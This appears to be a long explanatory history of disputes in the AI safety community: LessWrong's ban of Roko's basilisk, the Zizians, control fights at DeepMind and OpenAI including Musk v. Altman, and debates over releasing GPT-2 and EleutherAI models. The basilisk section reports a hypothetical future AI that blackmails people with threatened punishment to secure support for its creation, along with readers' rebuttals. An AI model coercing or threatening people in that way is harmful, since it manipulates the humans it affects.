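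People with no obvious stake were more sympathetic to Loosemore about the ban than about his arguments. One member who had been on SL4 at the time thought Yudkowsky was basically correct but the ban was out of proportion. Another, who had seen many of the emails, said Loosemore was undiplomatic but obviously not a troll. Someone who reread the whole debate found him mostly knowledgeable but "somewhat dishonest, or at least extremely imprecise". Several people thought it obnoxious to ask for an outside judge in a scientific argument. That seems unfair, since Hertwig and Kahneman had used an arbiter, although theirs helped run new experiments and didn't simply rule on who was right.

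The ban seems to have hurt the list more than Loosemore had. According to the member who had seen the emails, traffic on SL4 fell for months, and many people moved to a new list that Goertzel started. Another commenter cautioned that people often leave after any public argument. Even so, a moderator who had not been Loosemore's main opponent could have told him to drop the subject, and the list might have kept both him and the people who left.

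### Roko's post

After Loosemore lost his place on a list, Yudkowsky went further in July 2010 and banned a subject. A LessWrong user called Roko had posted an argument, now known as Roko's basilisk, that a future AI might punish people for not having helped to create it. "Basilisk", the name of a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, here means an idea that harms whoever learns of it. The fullest account, the Alignment Forum's undated article *Roko's basilisk*, gives one side, since the site is closely tied to LessWrong.

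Roko started from two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was coherent extrapolated volition, the goal based on humanity's collective desires. The other was timeless decision theory, which was meant to let two agents cooperate when each can predict the other, even if neither can affect the other. Suppose Alice lives now, Bob is an AI somebody will build later, and Alice knows exactly how Bob will reason. If Bob would punish people who didn't help him, Alice already knows this, so the threat gives her a reason to help even before Bob exists.

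Roko suggested that an otherwise good AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risk of human extinction but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing it. It would do so because the threat would bring in more donations, sooner. It would have most reason to target people who had thought about this argument, since they could best predict its behaviour. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of the kind Yudkowsky proposed, but many later accounts wrongly described the post as an attempt to frighten people into donating.

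Most LessWrong readers rejected the argument. Once Bob exists, punishing Alice would use up resources and couldn't change what she did, so he would do better if she believed the threat and he never carried it out. Alice can also adopt a policy of ignoring blackmail, which gives Bob no reason to threaten her. Nobody knows a future AI's reasoning in nearly the detail the argument requires.

Yudkowsky was furious and replied to Roko, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He said he was banning the post so that it wouldn't give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. Roko's post had said that one person at the Singularity Institute had been having nightmares. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone, himself included, knew enough for the blackmail to work, but he thought people should be extremely careful. He deleted the post and its comments, and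 banned the topic from the site.

He later wrote on Reddit that he had been foolish to yell. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko's version might be right, but he had feared that some variant might work. Since the idea could do readers no good, he said, he saw no reason to leave it up. This is broadly consistent with what he wrote in 2010, but the tone is very different, and readers at the time could reasonably have concluded that he was frightened.

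Yudkowsky banned the post and the topic, but nothing in the surviving discussion indicates that he banned Roko. Roko removed the rest of his own contributions. According to one person who had read the post, Roko had come to agree that spreading the idea was dangerous, and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* also reports that he regretted it. He later deleted a comment claiming that a senior member of the institute had criticized him for being unwilling to suffer torture for the cause. Some readers assumed the institute had made him delete it, until he said nobody had asked him to.

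The most extreme protest came from a user called waitingforgodel, who had promised to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% every time LessWrong censored something. *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, posted late in 2010, announced that Yudkowsky had just deleted another post and that waitingforgodel had carried out the promise. Waitingforgodel did this by sending emails promoting a law that conservatives would like and that would make a dangerous AI more likely to arrive before a safe one, and compared it to a fine for not wearing a seat belt. A commenter who also disliked the censorship multiplied 0.0001% by the world's population and got about 6,790 expected deaths.

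Readers were divided about the ban. One was glad of the ban and resented anyone who kept bringing up the subject. Another had read the post and found it "just really silly". A third did not take the argument seriously at first and became badly distressed only after learning that Yudkowsky had censored it. This reader blamed much of the distress on existing anxiety and depression, but the case is still an example of the ban causing the harm it was supposed to prevent.

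It is harder to say whether Roko should have posted it at all. If he believed the argument, he was exposing readers to a risk of torture, and he could have written privately to the people designing such an AI. But LessWrong was then the main place where people discussed AI safety, and he was pointing out what he saw as a terrible flaw in a plan that many of them supported. Yudkowsky's rule that such ideas don't benefit readers fits a post like this poorly, since anyone deciding whether to support the plan would want to know about the flaw.

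The ban failed badly at keeping people from hearing about the idea. Within months someone added it to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a site that mocks fringe beliefs, and wrote that LessWrong's members really believed it. RationalWiki was the main source on the subject for several years, because the people who could have corrected it weren't allowed to discuss the idea on their own site. In 2014 *Slate* ran an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and the webcomic xkcd mentioned it. When Yudkowsky tried to explain himself on xkcd's Reddit forum, the moderators deleted his comment, though they later restored it. A commenter on *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the affair, wrote that Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people were learning about the idea from RationalWiki. Errors have also persisted, and IFLScience attributes Roko's sentence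 about the nightmares to Yudkowsky. LessWrong lifted the ban after about five years.

### The Center for Applied Rationality and Jessica Taylor's account

CFAR's departure from the Singularity Institute in 2012 was friendlier and did not come from a dispute. Its teaching was useful to many people who had no interest in AI, so it made sense to give the work its own staff and donors. The two organizations still worked near each other in Berkeley and ran programmes together, and in late 2016 CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety. Someone who fell out with one organization would therefore meet many of the same people at the other.

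Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the institute (by then renamed MIRI), described this circle in a LessWrong post in October 2021. She had suffered a psychotic episode in 2017 and thought her surroundings had contributed. Colleagues believed that AI might soon kill everyone, and that a careless remark about how to build it could bring this closer. MIRI kept some of its research secret even from other staff. Taylor wrote that this secrecy made it hard to check her fears against anyone else's judgement. She compared MIRI and CFAR with Leverage Research, another Bay Area organization, whose former member Zoe Curzi had just published an account of psychological harm there.

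Some readers thought the comparison with Leverage was unfair. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that Taylor had left out the important influence of a circle around Michael Vassar, the institute's former president. Taylor disputed parts of his account. Outsiders have almost no way to settle the dispute, which concerned private conversations and the cause of an illness. Taylor's account is strong evidence of what working there was like for her, but weaker evidence on whether MIRI caused her breakdown. In a marked change from 2010, LessWrong left her post up, and its users argued about it at great length.

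### The Zizians

A much smaller group broke with the same circle completely. The press calls them the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had attended CFAR programmes and came to regard CFAR and MIRI as corrupt. In November 2019 LaSota and three others, in masks and robes, blocked the way into a retreat centre in Sonoma County, California, where CFAR was holding an alumni event. They accused the organizations of misconduct and of discriminating against transgender women. Sheriff's deputies arrested all four.

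The later violence was mostly against people outside the AI world. In November 2022 someone stabbed Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, during a dispute with tenants linked to the group. Lind survived and shot dead one of the tenants, Emma Borhanian, who had been at the 2019 protest. Prosecutors charged two others with attempting to murder Lind. At the end of that year, the parents of another of LaSota's associates were killed at their home in Pennsylvania.

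On 17 January 2025 an attacker stabbed Lind to death, and prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with his murder. Three days later a gunfight during a traffic stop in Vermont killed David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, one of the two people in the car. In August 2025 a federal grand jury indicted the other, Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's murder. Police in Maryland had arrested LaSota that February, and a federal grand jury later brought a firearms charge. As of August 2025, LaSota faced no charges for any of the killings, and no court had convicted anyone over the deaths.

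## Who should control an AGI laboratory

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI argued over who should control an AGI laboratory because they expected whoever controlled the first AGI to have enormous power over everyone else. They considered giving control to a founder everyone trusted, a parent company with an ethics board, a nonprofit board, or several founders jointly.

A founder with full control who understands the danger can act fast and turn away investors who want to cut corners, but nobody can remove that founder if they turn out to be wrong or untrustworthy. A rich parent company can pay for the research, and an ethics board is supposed to stop it from misusing the results, though the parent usually chooses the board. A nonprofit's directors don't owe anyone a profit, so they can put safety first even when it is expensive. But the nonprofit still needs money, and few donors give billions.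 If several founders share control, each can stop the others from doing something terrible, but each can also block useful decisions, and they may fall out.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind chose Google over Elon Musk as its buyer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Demis Hassabis extensively for a biography, described how Musk told Hassabis that people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk didn't have the computers it needed. Google had them, and bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million.

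Google also agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. Outsiders never learned much about the board. The Guardian asked about it several times and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said the board was internal, had convened and was "progressing very well". DeepMind wouldn't name its members or say what they discussed. The board may have restrained Google in private, but there is no public evidence that it did.

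DeepMind's senior managers evidently wanted something stronger. They negotiated with Google for years to get an independent legal structure for their more sensitive research. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces the start of the report.

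DeepMind didn't deny it. In a statement that The Verge Today reproduces, a spokesperson said the company had "explored different structures" over the years and still had "operational autonomy". Operational autonomy meant DeepMind could run its own daily work, but the talks had been about who would have the final say. Oversight of DeepMind's future work went to Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives.

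Google had a reasonable case for keeping control of DeepMind. By Mallaby's estimate, it was spending nearly a billion dollars a year on DeepMind's research in London, and few owners would pay that much and then give up control. DeepMind's leaders had no other backer of that size, which may be why the dispute ended without a mass departure. Hassabis even gained power inside Google in April 2023, when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the combined laboratory.

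Conditions attached to a sale may not last either. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on LessWrong, the researcher Alex Turner resigned and described how he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. It adds that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't check exactly what Google promised. But a founder who sells a company and stays on as an employee can do little to enforce such a promise except threaten to quit.

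### OpenAI as an answer to Google

On 25 May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Musk. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had concluded that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of nonprofit. This and other emails from the period appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation of material from court filings and OpenAI's blog posts.

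A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz never joined the board.

By November the plan was for a nonprofit with Altman, Musk, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders elected by the board as directors. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with a charity beside it. The founders went ahead with the nonprofit anyway. Musk told them to announce $1 billion in funding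 so they wouldn't look hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give.

The rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind was intense from the start. On launch day, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked Musk whether he could raise their salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

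The published emails don't explain what Hassabis had done to earn this description. One reader of the compilation suggested that the founders were simply worried about Google, which had just bought the only serious AGI company. In Mallaby's account, Musk had another motive, since he had recently failed to buy DeepMind himself. The founders seem to have sincerely feared that one company would control AGI, but they also knew that the nonprofit's moral appeal helped them recruit. Altman told Musk that new staff were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

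Musk was just as wary of Microsoft. In September 2016, the company offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would help promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and let either side end the deal at any time, and Musk agreed as long as Microsoft didn't use the deal in its marketing.

### Musk's terms in 2017

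In 2017 OpenAI's founders realized they might need far more money than donors would give. Sutskever, by then its chief scientist, told Musk in June that a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before to stay competitive. In July he wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, but that someone could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

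OpenAI's immediate request was for about 4,400 more graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, for up to $12 million plus running costs. Sutskever was right that costs would soar, and if anything his estimate was too low, since Microsoft alone later invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some of his other forecasts were badly wrong, such as his prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

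The next day Greg Brockman, another co-founder, met Musk and reported afterwards that Musk thought the nonprofit structure had been the right one early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

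They soon got stuck on control. In late August Brockman and Sutskever spoke to Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, who sent him seven unresolved questions. Brockman and Sutskever insisted only on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but wanted him to have less control if he spent less time. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company.

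The talks continued, and Musk wanted most of the shares. A text message from 4 September describes him as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60, presumably per cent. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a reply to his lawsuit, attributes the message to Zilis, but the compilation attributes it to Brockman. Brockman seems more likely, because the message continues his answer to a question from Zilis. The attribution matters somewhat because Zilis worked closely with Musk, while Brockman was negotiating against him. According to OpenAI, Musk also said on a call that he didn't care about the shares personally and just needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

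On 13 September Musk set out his plan for the board. The first investors, mostly Musk, would have the right to appoint four directors. Common shareholders would fill three more seats with Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or, more likely, 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. If everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose."

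Musk's plan had a serious loophole because it allowed him to give up control but did not require it. Any new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so on a board of seven, Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their majority indefinitely. Musk may not have intended this. He wrote late at night, said he was super tired, and expected directors to be reasonable.

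Musk also said he would need to be chief executive. Two days later, according to OpenAI, his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. to carry out the plan. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

### The "Honest Thoughts" email

On 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". The two had come close to signing, and they told Musk they would still give up shares and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, if working with him required it. But they said his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

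Musk had apparently argued that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever's best protection was their freedom to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so leaving wouldn't stop anything. They said OpenAI existed partly to prevent "an AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create. They thought it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, when another structure was possible.

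They had doubts about Altman too, writing that they couldn't fully trust his judgement in the negotiations, didn't understand why he wanted the chief executive's title so much, and had heard his reasons change. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with standing his ground over who would control AGI in the long run when they were ready to ignore the problem. He may have been right, but he wasn't neutral, because he wanted the top job himself.

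The email is unusually good evidence because it embarrassed the people who wrote it. They admitted that they hadn't pushed harder on control because the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced them. They had also kept quiet about their concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk or Altman. They wanted all four founders to meet that day.

Musk replied nine minutes later that it was "the final straw". He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. An hour later he added that his earlier offer no longer stood either. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

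Brockman and Sutskever then agreed to keep the nonprofit. Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in them, found their messages inconsistent and sometimes childish, and was taking ten days away to think. Altman also said that "Holden" was irked by the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes "Holden" to be Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, then an OpenAI director. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't made a firm commitment, and the emails give Karnofsky's view only third-hand.

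### Tesla and Musk's exit

The founders still had no way to raise billions. In January 2018 they considered selling a cryptocurrency, but members of the safety team worried about it, and Musk thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said he would cut his involvement to near zero unless things improved.

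Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead Tesla's AI work, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use Tesla as its "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help perfect self-driving cars within two or three years, and car sales would then pay for AGI. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind had spent $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and he didn't think OpenAI could keep up on its own. He thought that if OpenAI kept publishing its research, Google could copy every advance and use it on a larger scale, and that building a product from scratch would distract the researchers and bring in pushy investors. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever, calling Karpathy "exactly right", though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google.

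By OpenAI's account, Tesla would have provided a billion-dollar budget immediately, but the staff didn't want to work there. Brockman and Sutskever had other reasons to refuse. In September they had objected to buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximize returns for its shareholders. Joining Tesla would also have made Musk chief executive of OpenAI's parent company, four months after they had refused him control.

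Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead. He told Musk that its biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. OpenAI publicly attributed his departure to a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work. The conflict was real, because Musk told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but the emails show he had also lost a fight over control and was unhappy with how his co-founders were running OpenAI. A month later, Zilis reminded him that he was technically still on the board and had to send a one-line resignation.

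In December Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and that it needed billions a year "immediately or forget it". OpenAI did become relevant, but only after raising the kind of money he said it needed. When Altman showed him the plan for the capped-profit company in March 2019, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

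### xAI and the 2025 restructuring

Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, according to OpenAI. Five years earlier he had said that only Tesla could raise enough money, but xAI raised billions from investors as a separate company. Musk ran it as founder and chief executive, an arrangement that Brockman and Sutskever had rejected for OpenAI. This weakens his complaint that turning OpenAI into a business made it dangerous, though it doesn't prove that they were right about his intentions in 2017.

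In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would no longer control the business. Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, and the board refused. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

The restructuring took effect that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, the type of company Musk's wealth manager had registered in 2017, and it no longer capped investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so a nonprofit still formally controls the company. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, so it seems less likely that one board would overrule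 the other. Musk has no part in the new structure, but it closely resembles the company with a parallel nonprofit that he suggested in 2015.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case reached trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. He said the defendants had broken this duty and unjustly enriched themselves by moving the nonprofit's staff and technology into a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

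Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, remove Altman from the board. Reports differ on the damages he sought. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) puts them at $150 billion and reports that Musk wanted the money to go to a charitable trust. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) puts them at $134 billion.

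Musk said that he gave $38 million to a charity and that his co-founders turned it into a fortune for themselves. Some of the exhibits supported this. When Altman asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, Musk texted back that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. When Musk left the board, he wrote that he would keep paying the rent and support the nonprofit "in spirit". His lawyers said that Brockman's stake in the company was now worth $30 billion and that Altman had held more than $1.65 billion in firms that later did business with OpenAI. One of those firms was Cerebras, a chipmaker that the founders had considered buying in 2017.

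The 2017 emails also support Musk's case more than OpenAI's account suggests. After the talks collapsed, he told his co-founders either to leave or to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and they chose the nonprofit. He also warned that he might be paying for their start-up. He had been willing to discuss one for-profit company, but that didn't commit him to accepting a different one after he had left.

OpenAI says that everyone, including Musk, saw in 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm. By its account, Musk wanted to control that arm, left when he couldn't, predicted OpenAI would fail, and sued after it succeeded and he had become a competitor. The emails support most of this. They also weaken Musk's claim to have insisted on a pure charity, since he had proposed an ordinary company alongside the nonprofit before OpenAI launched. His complaint that OpenAI abandoned open-source AI is also weak, because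 he had agreed by email in January 2016 that it would share less of its science as AGI drew closer. The defendants added that his donations came with no conditions specific enough to create a trust, and that the nonprofit's share of the company was now worth about $200 billion.

The case depended on whether Musk had met the deadline to sue. He had three years, so he had to show that he couldn't reasonably have discovered the alleged breach before 2021. He said he realized it only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. His messages partly support this, since he texted Altman that October and called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch". But he had seen the plan for the capped-profit company in March 2019. The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the deadline.

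On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. According to The Decoder, the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity. The jurors also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival.

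The jurors heard little about whether any of this made AI more dangerous. Each side accused the other of neglecting safety, but the judge repeatedly barred evidence on the subject because the case was about a charitable trust. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was warning about OpenAI's for-profit structure while building his own for-profit AI company.

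Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's article covers only this announcement, and it is unclear whether he has filed. The judge suggested he would struggle on appeal because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

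The companies are still fighting in other courts. xAI accused OpenAI of getting Xuechen Li, an xAI engineer, to steal trade secrets. In June 2026 another judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced the theft, the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also sued Apple and OpenAI over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. It settled with Apple in September but kept its antitrust claims against OpenAI, Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported.

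## Publish or withhold research and models

Musk also complained that OpenAI had stopped sharing its work. AI developers have argued about sharing since before OpenAI had a model worth withholding. A laboratory can publish papers that explain a model, the code used to train it, or its weights, which are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with the weights can run the model and retrain it for other purposes. A laboratory can also keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on the laboratory's computers and get text back.

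The first argument for openness is that it lets outsiders test a company's claims and look for flaws that the company would lose money by admitting. The second is that openness spreads power, which is the main reason Ben Goertzel wants AGI developed in public. The third is that it speeds up safety research, because studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, and few universities can afford to train a large model themselves.

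The case for withholding is that some users will do harm, and that every published advance helps rivals, including careless ones. A company can cut off an API customer who misuses a model, but it can't recall downloaded weights, and people who have them can train away its safeguards.

The two sides disagree mostly about how dangerous a given model is and how long withholding it would delay everyone else. If other groups will build the same thing within six months, secrecy delays them by six months at most, and outsiders can't check the model in the meantime. The delay isn't worth losing those checks for a model that writes spam, but it might be for one that helps people make biological weapons.

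### OpenAI's promise to share

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world (quoted in Fortune, 2015). This promise was weaker than many people remember. Six months earlier, Altman had told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

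On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an acquaintance of Musk's emailed him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world less safe. The email linked to an essay by Scott Alexander that asked whether AI should be open. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever answered within the hour. Sutskever took the essay to be about a hard takeoff. He wrote that if one happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes",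 and Musk replied "Yup".

The remark about recruitment is embarrassing because it suggests that OpenAI was advertising a policy its leaders already expected to drop. But they didn't keep the plan entirely to themselves. In March 2016 Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was best in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the answer. OpenAI took much the same position in its public charter in April 2018. Anyone who had read only the launch announcement could still reasonably feel misled.

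### GPT-2

OpenAI first withheld a major model, GPT-2, on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent English, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its outputs were reasonable.

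OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the training code and data. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but thought that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give everyone time to discuss the problem. Sutskever wrote the post with, among others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

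Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was trying to create hype, and objected that they couldn't verify or replicate the work. According to a retrospective from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly approved, even though some of them didn't think GPT-2 was especially risky. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing the hints up.

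OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages between February and November, with versions of 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the staged release, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits of each size. Outside partners did some of this work. In one experiment described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, a person picked out the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

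By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. But nobody had publicly released a model the size of the full GPT-2, and two other groups had copied OpenAI's staged release. So withholding the model delayed public access by some months, partly because other developers chose to cooperate.

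When the full model came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available, so releasing it added little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and other ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which isn't good enough, because a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million human-written texts.

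This makes the lack of known misuse hard to interpret. If people can't reliably detect machine-written text, they will miss some misuse, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The staged release may have helped, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The second explanation seems more likely, because nothing dramatic happened after November either. OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of misuse but expected it too soon. In May 2024 it reported that covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its much better models, without reaching large audiences. It could find and ban the operators' accounts because they had used its own service.

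### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. OpenAI and other researchers talked him out of it. His replica was weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a hostile anonymous assessment from 2023. Leahy admitted that his code for measuring its performance was wrong and that he had mixed his training and test data. He released the model that November, a week after OpenAI released the original.

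The next year, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper but offered access only through an API. In July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. They started with Google chips that Leahy could still use from his GPT-2 project. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) admits that the group didn't expect to get very far but had nothing better to do at the height of a pandemic. Stella Biderman, who later led the group, told the Senate that the founders thought withholding GPT-3 stifled innovation and research on the technology's limitations and biases.

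OpenAI hadn't released its training data, so the volunteers assembled their own collection of text, the Pile, and published a paper about it on New Year's Day 2021. They released two GPT-Neo models that March, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in June. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, supplied the chips for that model in return for thanks and a public release.

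EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argues that safety researchers need large models because some abilities appear only at larger sizes. GPT-3 already existed and nothing terrible had happened, so the group was confident that models of that size couldn't end the world and thought it was a good time to study them. It also thought that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed that simply making a model bigger worked. It reasoned that any well-funded group could then copy GPT-3, and that the most dangerous groups were likely to have money. But it said it would keep private any model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters.

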